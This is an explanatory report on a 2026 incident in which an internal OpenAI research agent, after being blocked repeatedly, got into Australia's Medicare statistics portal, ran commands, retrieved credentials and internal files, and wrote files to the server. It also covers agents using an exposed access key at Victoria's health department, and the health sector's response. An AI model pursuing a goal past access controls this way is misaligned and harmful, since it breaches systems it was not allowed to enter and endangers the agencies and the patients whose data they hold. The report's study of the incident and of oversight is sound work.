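# What the 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal means for AI in health care

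## What did the OpenAI agent do, and what health data did it reach?

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally for training and evaluation, and had given it a research question about public spending on medicines. The company had found the incident in its own records by mid-August and told the Australian government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September. Neither OpenAI nor the government has reported any evidence that the agent reached the records of individual patients.

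An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, which it chooses itself, using tools such as a browser or code. A chatbot answers a question with text, while an agent given the same question can search the web, download a table, write a short program to add up the columns, and look elsewhere if the figure it needs is missing. A person sets the goal and often sees only the result, without approving the steps in between.

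Australia's Medicare covers citizens and permanent residents of all ages, and pays some or all of the cost of seeing a doctor, having tests or being treated in a public hospital. The US programme of the same name, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over, was not involved in these events. Services Australia, a federal agency, runs the Australian scheme, as well as child support and Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits. Through these programmes it holds data on about 27.5 million Australians, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO).

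The website that the agent entered is much smaller than those holdings. The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, or Medicare statistics portal, publishes totals on services and spending. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes it as a service from which researchers, journalists and anyone else can download figures anonymously. These figures are aggregate statistics, meaning totals or averages over many people, such as what one state spent on a medicine in a year. A patient-level record is data about one identifiable or potentially identifiable patient, such as a named resident's prescription. The incident's importance for health care depends mostly on which of these two kinds of data the agent could reach.

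### The research task and the access

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released through parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team was using an internal model for internet research into public medicine spending. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a detailed but second-hand summary of OpenAI's later statement, says the question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The answer would be an aggregate statistic, so the agent did not need anyone's medical record, but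 it had trouble finding the figures.

According to Information Age, the agent first tried and failed to access non-public medical data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the federal body that compiles national health and welfare statistics. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal between about 4 and 5 am Australian Eastern Standard Time on Friday 19 June and retrieved both public and non-public data.

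Albanese described the same sequence in general terms. The agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information, and gained access to areas it was not authorised to enter. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia adds that the agent needed no private account or password. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". Whether "hack" is the right word is disputed, partly because so much of the portal was already open to the public.

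Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and according to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI calls it experimental and internal-only. AI companies run such models to measure what they can do and to train them, which involves having them attempt many tasks and adjusting them based on the results. The effects usually stay inside the company, but this task gave the model access to the live internet, where it reached the websites of real agencies. OpenAI's statement and apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), says that the company's models had "accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation.

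Sources disagree on the date of the access, almost certainly because of the time difference. Albanese and OpenAI's critics in the press give 18 June, while the timeline from the tabled documents gives 19 June. Four in the morning on 19 June in Canberra is eleven in the morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Counted in one time zone, the government waited 83 days to hear of the breach. Many reports said 84, a count that runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of OpenAI's email.

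### What the agent read and what it wrote

OpenAI has described what the agent obtained more than once, and its later descriptions included more. The earliest is an email that its security team sent to Services Australia on 10 September, quoted in Information Age. The team listed portions of internal program files and settings, a list of files, and "a small test file" that the agent created on the server and read back. The team also wrote that a review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or established ongoing access.

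When the incident became public two weeks later, OpenAI still said its review had found no evidence that anyone's records had been accessed (Compton, 2026, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*). According to Novaknown, OpenAI acknowledged at that stage that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of OpenAI's 28 September statement, the company said that the model had run commands on the system, looked at source code, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and written files. Credentials are passwords, keys or similar tokens that prove a person or program has the right to enter a system. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI reversed itself on this point, because eighteen days earlier it had said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials.

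An aggregate table is harmless to the people counted in it as long as nobody can be identified. The credentials matter more than the file names because they may give access to something else. Nothing published so far shows what they were for, or that the agent used them. Albanese said on 24 September that the evidence then available showed no broader compromise of the Services Australia network. That is somewhat reassuring, but he said it four days before OpenAI published its fuller account, while the investigation was still under way.

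The written files have also caused confusion. Albanese said, on the advice of Services Australia, that the agent had written files to an internal server and that this was under further investigation. Novaknown noted the same day that OpenAI's published account did not corroborate him. The email of 10 September, which ministers later released, largely settles the question, because it shows that OpenAI had told the agency about the test file two weeks before Albanese spoke. According to Bot Mutiny, the cybersecurity news service The Record had suggested, before OpenAI's public post, that the files might have been chart images, which the portal has generated on every chart request since at least 2018. That may well explain some of the files, but not the test file that the agent created and then read back.

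OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent accessed patient-level records. The government says that "at this stage" it believes no personal information was accessed. Albanese described the portal's contents as non-sensitive information on matters such as spending, and one would not expect a site built to publish totals to hold patients' files. These are good reasons to think that no patient's privacy suffered, but they are not an independent finding. The statements come from the company whose agent breached the portal and the government responsible for the portal, and neither has released the agent's activity logs.

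The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has been assisting with a forensic investigation. When Albanese announced the investigation, it was meant to establish, among other things, whether the agent had affected other government systems. It appears to have published no findings as of early December 2026. The public's information since September has come from OpenAI's statement, a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and the tabled correspondence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's plans for legislation, which include a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

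### The other government websites

The portal was one of several Australian sites OpenAI's agents had visited. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists the four organisations the company named. Two are federal, Services Australia and the Institute of Health and Welfare. The other two are state bodies, Victoria's health department and the Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research in New South Wales. OpenAI says its models accessed no individual records at any of the four. The cases otherwise differ a good deal, and Bot Mutiny describes what the company said about each.

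At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents retrieved statistics that appear to have been public. Separate attempts to get around the access controls failed. OpenAI did not tell the institute until 24 September, the day of the public disclosure. It said the activity had not met its thresholds for disclosure because the access seemed consistent with what the public could see. The company has not said what those thresholds are, but a failed attempt to reach protected health data apparently did not meet them.

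The Victorian case involved the data most similar to that in the Medicare case. The agents found an exposed access key for the reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information, and retrieved its report configurations and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear whether this material should have been accessible. Whoever left the key exposed made a mistake, and a person might also have found it, but would have had to decide whether to use it. OpenAI told the department on 10 September, the same day it told Services Australia.

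The New South Wales bureau publishes crime figures and holds little or no relevant health data. A model used its public Crime Mapping Tool, and the system returned application settings, operational jobs and logs, and information about the website. The bureau heard from OpenAI on 18 September.

The list may not be complete. Information Age, reporting on the 6 October hearing, put the number of Australian government websites at "at least five" but did not name a fifth. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, but that this could change. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. It was still working through around 50 petabytes of data on possible cases, using about 7,000 processors and spending more than US$500,000 a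 day.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites in May and June. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases in its own review. It is unclear whether the Medicare access was part of the same activity.

### From the access to the disclosure

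The government announced the access 97 days after it happened. The dates below are in Australian time. According to the tabled documents, word reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email. The date for the office is calculated from that interval, and it fits Albanese's remark that he and his office heard "on the weekend".

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since previous event | Days since access |
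|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | – | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 1 | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 4 | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 4 | 92 |
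| 24 September | Albanese announces it publicly | 5 | 97 |

Nobody appears to have known about the breach during the first and longest interval. OpenAI found it only because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, which led the company to review what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia had not detected anything. At the October hearing, Kwon agreed with the suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency. This is perhaps the most uncomfortable fact in the chronology for an organisation that holds health data, because an operator with worse intentions would not have written.

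OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. Kwon said the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He conceded that it should have told them much sooner, and that it is better to inform people even with partial information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, was acting prime minister when he met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, and has said that Altman did not mention the breach.

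OpenAI's notice was easy to miss. It was emailed at 2.42 am to Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The five-paragraph email named the affected statistics page and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and found the email at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its subject was a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one. On the Monday, the cybersecurity team began checking whether the weakness was real, while work to repair and harden the system went on. The team's head, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives in the agency "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". The wording may have slowed the response, because such a team gets reports of website weaknesses far more routinely than news that another company's AI agent has already got through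 one.

On Tuesday 15 September the team confirmed the vulnerability with the help of its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. The agency reported it the same day to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Signals Directorate. Gallagher heard towards the end of that week. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email, as did the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute, three bodies whose work covers such incidents. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the company had offered them.

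The tabled messages show that by then government staff were worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to. Albanese announced it first, from New York, where he was attending the United Nations. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the news early on the morning of 24 September in Australia. Albanese had spoken to Altman that day and complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He announced a taskforce to review the incident and said the government would take advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. When the first journalist asked how many of the country's 27 million people had been affected, Albanese replied that there was no evidence that any had.

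## How did KFF and others in health care read the breach?

KFF, an American health policy organisation, discussed the breach five days after Albanese announced it, in a podcast episode on what health care should do about AI. By then a senior Australian minister had called the impact minor, and the health trade press had begun to ask what such an agent might do with access to patient records. The large medical and hospital associations appear not to have commented on the breach publicly.

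KFF, formerly the Kaiser Family Foundation, researches health policy, polls Americans about their experiences with health care, and runs a national newsroom, KFF Health News. It has no connection with Kaiser Permanente, the insurer and hospital operator. In spring 2026, KFF launched a weekly podcast, *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*. In KFF's *Podcast Trailer* (2026), Kahn explained the name by saying that caring for patients depends on a business that works. The podcast's first series is about AI, and its guests deploy the technology, deal with its consequences or make policy on it.

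### The guardrails episode

KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI's Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) came out on 29 September as the podcast's seventeenth episode. KFF introduces the breach as another case of "AI agents going rogue", in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website "containing health care data". Kahn focuses on what this implies when, in KFF's words, "these same kinds of AI systems are already at work in hospitals". KFF says they are used for billing, scheduling and, increasingly, decisions about patients.

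The phrase "health care data" is accurate, but many listeners probably pictured medical records. The agent is known to have obtained only statistics, program files and, according to OpenAI's later account, credentials.

Kahn uses the phrase "these same kinds" to connect the Australian breach to American hospitals. The phrase is right in the sense that a hospital's billing agent and OpenAI's agent may both be AI models that choose their own steps and use tools. But OpenAI's agent was an experimental model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. It also entered the portal from outside, whereas a hospital gives its own agent an account and a job to do. The comparison is a reasonable basis for asking questions, but the breach alone doesn't show that a hospital's agent would behave the same way.

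Kahn headed the Federation of American Hospitals, which lobbies for investor-owned hospitals, for more than two decades. He is now a senior visiting fellow at KFF and holds posts at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and the University of Southern California. His guest in the conversation, Stephen Klasko, is a physician who used to run Jefferson Health, a large hospital system in Philadelphia. Klasko works with General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that invests in health technology, and is chief executive of the Health Assurance Foundation. KFF presents him as someone who works both with the laboratories that build AI and on patient care.

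By KFF's account, Klasko says there is time to act and that a "pause" isn't the answer. He recommends four things:

- a commission on AI in health, modelled on the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001
- AI safety on the agendas of health systems' boards
- a "30-minute rule" for tackling rogue agents
- authority for frontline staff to "pull the plug"

This is a short summary of a conversation that lasted more than an hour, and Klasko may have explained the proposals in more detail or with more qualifications. KFF also says it occasionally uses AI tools to summarise interviews, and that its staff review and edit the summaries.

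The Australian timeline suggests that a 30-minute rule would be hard to keep. Services Australia had not noticed the access when OpenAI emailed it almost three months later, and nobody read the email for more than a day. A time limit on the response and the authority to shut down an agent both help only after someone has noticed a problem. That authority also covers only agents that the hospital runs. Services Australia could have taken the website offline, but it could not have switched off a model running on OpenAI's computers.

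A commission might uncover more of what remains unknown. The US commission on the September 11 attacks had the power to demand documents and testimony. An inquiry with similar powers could demand the agent's unpublished activity logs.

Klasko's opposition to a pause in AI development deserves some caution, because companies that General Catalyst invests in could lose a lot of money from one. But his view is common in medicine, and doctors with no investments at stake have made similar arguments.

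### What KFF's series had said before the breach

One of those doctors is Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. He appeared in KFF's *AI: As Much Peril As Promise?* (2026) on 19 May, a month before the agent got into the portal. Wachter argued that people should compare AI with existing health care rather than with perfection, and said that people in San Francisco can hardly find a primary care doctor. He also said the head of the Mayo Clinic had told him that going too slowly was a far greater risk than going too fast.

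Wachter would introduce AI first in tasks where a mistake does little damage. His hospital started with drafting notes and summarising charts, and he put writing requests for prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment) in the same group. He would leave recommending cancer treatments until later, because a wrong recommendation can kill. He expects AI to kill a patient eventually, and thinks medicine will get through the reaction only if hospitals have built enough trust by then and can show that more patients would have died under the older way of working.

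The breach complicates this ordering. Wachter ranks uses of AI by the damage that a wrong answer would do, which works well for the tools he was mostly describing, since a doctor can check the text they produce. But the agent was looking up how much a government spends per person on skin medicines, and a wrong figure would have injured nobody. The breach came from how it got the figure. A hospital using an agent also has to ask which systems the agent can reach. A billing agent may rank low on Wachter's scale and still have access to thousands of patients' accounts.

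His remarks on trust are more directly relevant. He told Kahn about a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco and made front-page news, although human drivers have probably killed thousands of cats. People hold new technology to a higher standard, he said, partly because it can repeat a mistake on a large scale. By that reasoning, an incident that harms hardly anyone can still reduce the trust hospitals need for later, more valuable uses of AI.

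KFF had also asked about guardrails before, in *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* (2026), which came out on 21 July with the subtitle "How High?" and featured Michelle Mello, a professor of law and of health policy at Stanford. Kahn and Mello discussed who makes the rules, who ensures that the technology gets things right, and who is accountable when it doesn't. The agent had entered the portal a month earlier, but apparently nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government knew yet. By late September, the title of Klasko's episode presupposed a lack of guardrails.

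Mello co-directs a Stanford group that assesses the ethics of AI tools proposed for use at the university's hospitals and clinics. A hospital can't do this for a model that another company is testing on the open internet, as OpenAI was doing with its agent. Her question about who is responsible for errors is harder to answer here, because Services Australia neither chose the agent nor agreed to let it in.

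The podcast's other September episodes show how little the field had worried about AI agents breaking into systems. On 8 September, KFF's *AI's Role in Health Care* (2026) collected guests' answers to Kahn's regular closing question, "What keeps you up at night?" KFF's summary lists the main concerns as deepfakes and misinformation, bias, and the loss of human connection. KFF's *AI: To Regulate, or Not to Regulate?* (2026) appeared on 22 September, two days before Australians learned of the breach. Its guest, Joe Grogan, who had led domestic policy in the White House during Donald Trump's first term, argued that the biggest threat in health care AI may be the wrong kind of regulation, rather than too little.

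Kahn's series covered the breach in Klasko's episode, but KFF's descriptions of the next six episodes do not mention it. In the first of those, Martin McKee, a professor of European public health in London, discussed whether Europe's binding rules offer an answer that a pause can't. Later guests described an Israeli hospital that plans to be fully AI-based by 2030, an AI platform that Berlin's Charité hospital built for itself, and the search for new drugs.

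### "Relatively minor"

Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, gave the mildest reading on the day of the disclosure. "The impact of this incident is relatively minor", he told reporters, as quoted in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He said the data were aggregated medical statistics, that no individual's medical data had been accessed, and that the system had not been "in any way compromised".

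Marles was trying to reassure the public, with good reason. Australians who hear "Medicare" and "hack" together will think of their own medical history, and some reports encouraged them to. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, wrote of a breach of the "universal healthcare system", which overstates the breach of a website of spending tables.

Of his three statements of fact, the first is right but incomplete, since the agent had also retrieved program files. The second is probably true, but Marles stated it as settled. On the same day, according to the Prime Minister's published transcript, Albanese said only that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. The third, that the system had not been compromised in any way, is the least accurate. The agent had created a file on the server and, by OpenAI's later account, had also run commands and retrieved credentials.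 Security specialists would ordinarily call a system compromised if an outsider could do those things. Albanese ruled out only a broader compromise of the agency's network, and nothing published since contradicts him.

Marles was describing the damage to patients as "minor", which is fair on the evidence so far. But he also said the government was taking the breach very seriously, and he called OpenAI's delay in reporting it "utterly unacceptable". The taskforce that Albanese had announced would examine whether the agent's actions broke Australian law and whether current laws suit what AI can now do.

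Katy Gallagher, the minister for finance and government services, drew a more practical lesson. According to *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026), she said the government would speed up its work on older websites, including the one the agent entered. She also said OpenAI should have used a more direct channel than a general mailbox. Her response treats the breach partly as a problem of old software, which any capable intruder might have exploited. That view is compatible with worry about AI agents, and a government can act on it without waiting for OpenAI.

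### A warning to holders of patient records

The first reports in the health trade press focused on the delay. On 24 September, Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) told British readers in its headline that OpenAI had taken months to tell officials. Redacción Médica's *Australia investiga a OpenAI tras la infiltración de un agente* (2026), written for readers in Spanish medicine, also highlighted Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken three months. Redacción Médica filed the story under health data protection, although the only health data known to be involved were statistics.

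A day later, in *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, Robinson (2026) wrote for the trade magazine Healthcare Digital that the incident raised fresh questions about how health organisations can protect patient data. Robinson argues that ordinary software follows steps a programmer has set, while an agent interprets a goal and works out its own steps across several systems. Health organisations also connect patient records to laboratories, medical devices and pharmacies, so an agent that goes further than intended may reach many other systems. Robinson thinks the difference between a tool that gives information and one that takes action will matter more as agents become part of electronic health records, the software in which hospitals keep patients' charts.

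Like Kahn, Robinson moves from an agent that came in from outside to agents that hospitals adopt themselves. The article also makes the incident look somewhat larger than it was. It says the agent accessed public and non-public files "across several government systems" and names all four organisations, but Mitchell reported the same day that the agent did not breach the other three. OpenAI's later account falls between the two, because it says agents used an exposed access key at the Victorian health department.

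Robinson's main outside source is Findlay Whitelaw, field chief information security officer at Exabeam, a cybersecurity company. Whitelaw asks how an organisation would know that an agent had begun to operate outside its authority, and how quickly. "We need visibility into what it actually does", she says, because its instructions are not a reliable guide. A post with her title usually involves dealing with customers, and she is recommending the kind of product Exabeam sells, which is software that watches computer systems for unusual behaviour.

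The same is true of several people Mitchell quotes. His article appeared in ChannelLife Australia, a publication for companies that resell technology, including such products.

| Speaker | What the company sells | What the speaker stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Gabrielle Hempel, Exabeam | Security monitoring | Agents may pursue legitimate goals in ways their operators did not foresee or authorise |
| Mathew Graham, Okta | Login and access management | Enforceable limits on access, clear ownership of an agent's actions, prompt notification |
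| Pieter Danhieux, Secure Code Warrior | Training in secure programming | Australians now face a real AI security risk close to home |
| Christopher Hills, BeyondTrust | Control of privileged accounts | AI works at machine speed and does not set off the alarms that people do |

A commercial interest is a reason to check these claims, and some of them are well supported. Hempel's description closely fits the known facts. OpenAI had set a legitimate research question, and the agent went past the portal's limits while looking for the answer. Whitelaw's question about detection is also the right one to ask Services Australia, which learned of the access only because OpenAI wrote to it.

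Hills's point about alarms is weaker. Services Australia missed the agent, but nobody has shown that it would have caught a person using the same weakness at four in the morning. A lack of alarms on an old website would explain the failure to detect the agent equally well. His remark that AI "executes what it is instructed to do" also fits this case poorly, because OpenAI says its models took actions the company had not intended.

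### The medical and hospital associations

Doctors' groups, digital health bodies and consumer organisations in Australia appear to have published no statement on the breach. The same seems true of the American associations that represent hospitals or help them with security. Security associations often warn members privately, so some hospitals may have received unpublished advice. Other groups may have seen little reason to speak while an investigation was still running and ministers were saying that no patient had been affected.

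The Australian Medical Association, which represents doctors, had asked for a dedicated group of health experts to guide the regulation of AI in health care a year earlier, in its August 2025 media release *AMA calls for expert clinical oversight of the use of AI*. The association's president, Danielle McMullen, called health care a high-risk sector that needs its own oversight. A group of health experts could judge whether an AI tool is safe to use with patients, but it would be less likely to find a weak point in a statistics website or to have any say over an American company's internal tests.

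The American Medical Association, a separate body with the same initials, released a governance framework for AI agents in October. Bruce (2026) reported it on 13 October in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, nineteen days after the breach became public. Such documents usually take months to write, and nothing suggests that the breach prompted this one. A more likely reason is that industry groups have been writing their own guidance for agents in the absence of federal regulation, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*.

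The principle in Bruce's headline is that an agent should gain clinical authority only as evidence builds that it deserves it. This is sensible for treatment decisions, and it resembles Wachter's advice to begin with tasks that can do little harm. But OpenAI's agent got into the portal without any clinical authority. A hospital could follow the principle strictly in the clinic and still give a billing or research agent far more access than its work requires.

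### Small harm and harmless behaviour

Marles and the trade press disagree less than their words suggest, because he was describing the damage and Robinson was mostly describing the conduct. Conduct can be dangerous without causing damage. Hospitals use the term "near miss" for an error that could have injured a patient but did not, because someone or something stopped it or because of luck. They ask staff to report near misses because the same error may injure the next patient.

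The Australian events fit this description fairly well. The agent's attempts to reach non-public medical data at the Institute of Health and Welfare failed, apparently because the institute's access controls held. Nothing comparable stopped it at the Medicare portal, where patients were safe mainly because the site exists to publish totals. Nobody has reported that the agent recognised a boundary there and turned back, so the limited damage is poor evidence that the agent's behaviour was harmless.

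But the comparison has a limit that people who read the breach as a warning tend to overlook. A near miss in an operating theatre is useful evidence about the next operation because the staff, equipment and procedure will be much the same. The portal was an old public website that an outsider could enter without a password, whereas a patient records system normally requires a login and tracks who opens each chart. The breach is strong evidence that an agent may carry on after a system has refused it, but much weaker evidence of what it would then find in a hospital.

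The agent's failed attempts at the Institute of Health and Welfare may be more informative on that point than its successful one at the portal. If it was trying to open more tables of totals, Marles's reading gains some support. If it was trying to open individual records to calculate the totals itself, the trade press was right to worry about patients, and only the institute's controls kept the incident minor. OpenAI should be able to tell from its logs which of these the agent was trying to do.

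## What do AI systems already do in hospital billing, scheduling and administration?

Most American hospitals already use AI for administrative tasks such as predicting which patients will miss an appointment, suggesting billing codes and drafting letters to insurers. In most of these uses, an employee decides what to do with the system's output. Companies also offer hospitals AI agents that can take the next step themselves, but no national survey appears to count the hospitals that use them. The lack of data matters for Kahn's comparison with the Australian breach because an agent got into the portal.

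### Scores, drafts and actions

ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, defines predictive AI as statistics and machine learning that classify people or give each of them a risk score, such as the chance of missing an appointment. The hospital decides how to use the score, and may have a clerk phone everyone above a certain level.

A drafting tool uses a language model to write text for a person to check. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) classes this as generative AI, meaning AI that creates new text, images or sound. Its examples include draft messages and suggested billing codes. The tool may read a whole chart, but a person must accept its text before it is used.

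An agent can run on the same language model as a drafting tool, but the hospital has also given it accounts in other programs, where it can change records and send things. A drafting tool becomes close to an agent once the hospital lets it send what it drafts. A hospital can therefore judge a product's risk better from the list of what it may read and change than from its name.

### What the adoption figures count

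An estimated 81% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used some form of AI in 2025, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). This is from the newest national data, the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology, which 2,203 hospitals answered between April and October 2025. The researchers weighted the answers to represent all such hospitals.

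| Use in 2025 | Share of hospitals | How the survey classes it |
|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI | 77% | Generative |
| Any predictive AI | 69% | Predictive |
| Scheduling | 53% | Predictive |
| Simplifying or automating billing | 53% | Predictive |
| Suggesting billing codes from the chart | 45% | Generative |
| Messages to patients | 42% | Generative |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% | Generative |
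| Prior authorizations | 30% | Generative |

The article's text gives 66% for predictive AI, but the 69% in its table fits the other totals better. The survey has no category for agents. Some may be counted in the existing categories, since a chatbot that books appointments is acting in other software, and "automating billing" could describe many kinds of software, including agents.

The share of hospitals using language models built into their electronic health record (EHR) nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Richwine and colleagues write that generative AI use more than doubled, but that somewhat overstates the growth because the 77% for 2025 also includes tools outside the EHR, which the 2024 figure from Everson and colleagues left out.

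ONC reported that among hospitals using predictive AI, 61% used it for billing in 2024, up from 36% in 2023. The 2025 figure of 53% is a share of all hospitals. As a share of hospitals using predictive AI, it would be above 70%, so billing use rose in 2025 even though 53% is lower than 61%.

Surveys of managers give different numbers because they measure different things. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a survey of 519 finance and billing leaders, run with the Healthcare Financial Management Association. It found that 80% of health systems were exploring, piloting or implementing generative AI for the revenue cycle in 2025. In a later survey with the same association, 37% were using generative AI for the revenue cycle, and 45% applied some kind of AI to denied claims. Deloitte found that about 30% of health systems were running generative AI at scale in selected areas, and 2% across the whole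 organisation.

The newest survey, also one of the smallest, is a poll of executives at 120 health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports that 75% of the systems were using at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. This poll didn't count agents separately either. The American Hospital Association (2026) again included AI questions in this year's survey, and if past timing holds, the results will come out in the second half of 2027.

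The evidence on agents consists of individual cases. In an Australian case, iTnews reported in October 2025 that Qualitas Health had deployed "Samantha", an agent based on Google's Gemini model, in 20 clinics, where it handles patient records. Such an agent starts with access to patient-level records, which OpenAI's agent is not known to have reached.

### Billing, from the visit to the appeal

Hospital billing begins before the patient arrives, when staff register the patient and check the insurance. After the visit, a coder translates the clinician's notes into standard codes for the diagnosis and treatment, and the insurer bases its payment on them. A coding tool reads the notes and test results and proposes the codes. It usually writes only to a draft bill, which a coder corrects or accepts. Some hospitals let software finish simple cases, such as routine X-rays, and have people check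 a sample afterwards. A wrong code outside the sample goes straight to the insurer.

Before a hospital submits a claim, a predictive model can estimate whether the insurer will refuse it. Becker's ASC Review, summarising advice from the American Hospital Association, says such models look for patterns in diagnosis, treatment and insurance data, and can find missing codes and duplicate entries. The model processes the new claim along with many old ones. It typically only shows a warning to a biller, who decides whether to correct the claim or send it unchanged.

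If the insurer refuses to pay, the hospital can appeal. A predictive model can rank refused claims by the money at stake and the chance of winning, and a language model can write the appeal letter. An agent can also collect the evidence and file the appeal.

Insurers use AI on the same claims. In a survey that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners released in 2025, 84% of commercial insurers said they used AI tools, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The insurers have consistently said they do not use AI to deny prior authorization requests. According to a summary of a KFF brief by the Medicare Rights Center, an American advocacy group, hospitals may use AI to bill and collect more while insurers use it to pay less, and the effect on the cost of care is unclear.

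### An illustration: one denied claim

In a hypothetical case, an insurer refuses to pay for a patient's knee scan, saying the claim contains no evidence that the patient tried physiotherapy first. The hospital gives the refusal to an AI agent and asks it to appeal.

| Step | What the agent does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the refusal and finds the reason and the deadline | Read access to the billing account and the insurer's messages |
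| 2 | Opens the chart and finds notes from six physiotherapy sessions | Read access to the patient's chart in the EHR |
| 3 | Looks up the insurer's rules for knee scans | Access to the insurer's published policies |
| 4 | Drafts the appeal and attaches the notes | Permission to copy records from the chart and save a draft |
| 5 | Waits while a billing specialist reads and approves the appeal | None |
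| 6 | Logs in to the insurer's website and uploads the appeal | An account on that website, and permission to send patient data outside the hospital |
| 7 | Notes the appeal in the billing account and checks for a reply | Write access to the billing account, and continued use of the website account |

These permissions are common, and a billing specialist would have most of them. Together, they let one program read medical records and send them to another organisation. The hospital would probably not grant chart access one patient at a time, so an agent that works through hundreds of denials may be able to open the charts of everyone with a denied claim, or of every patient.

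The billing specialist's approval in step 5 is the main safeguard in this version. If the hospital removes it for small claims, the agent can send the wrong patient's notes without anyone seeing them first. The specialist approves only the letter, after the agent has already read the chart, and would not ordinarily know which other pages the agent opened. Any source the agent reads, including the insurer's message, can also mislead it.

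The website account in step 6 is a practical problem because insurers' websites are usually built for human employees. An agent that uses an employee's login will appear in the insurer's logs as that employee.

### Scheduling and linked orders

Some models use a patient's past attendance and details of the visit to estimate whether the patient will miss an appointment. Staff may then call the patient or book a second person into the same slot. A hospital can also set its scheduling software to double-book automatically above a certain score. Nobody then approves the individual booking, and both patients may turn up.

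Hospitals use predictive models to estimate how long each operation will take. The models use records of earlier operations to propose a timetable, which a theatre manager can alter. According to Becker's ASC Review, hospitals with these tools report fewer last-minute cancellations.

Many appointment reminders need no AI, because a simple rule can send a text message the day before. Language models become useful when the patient replies in ordinary words, for example to ask for a later time. A drafting tool would prepare an answer for a clerk, while an agent could check the calendar, confirm who the patient is, cancel the old slot and book the new one. The agent needs write access to the appointment system, and the patient is often the only person who approves the change.

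A scan appointment may depend on a blood test a few days earlier, an interpreter, or an insurer's approval that covers only certain dates. An AI agent that can move the appointment but can't see these linked orders may leave the patient with a confirmed time for a scan that can't go ahead. Giving the agent access to the orders fixes this, but also lets it read and perhaps change clinical information. A hospital can reduce the risk by letting the agent move simple visits and having a clerk confirm changes to any visit with linked orders.

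### Messages, referrals and requests for approval

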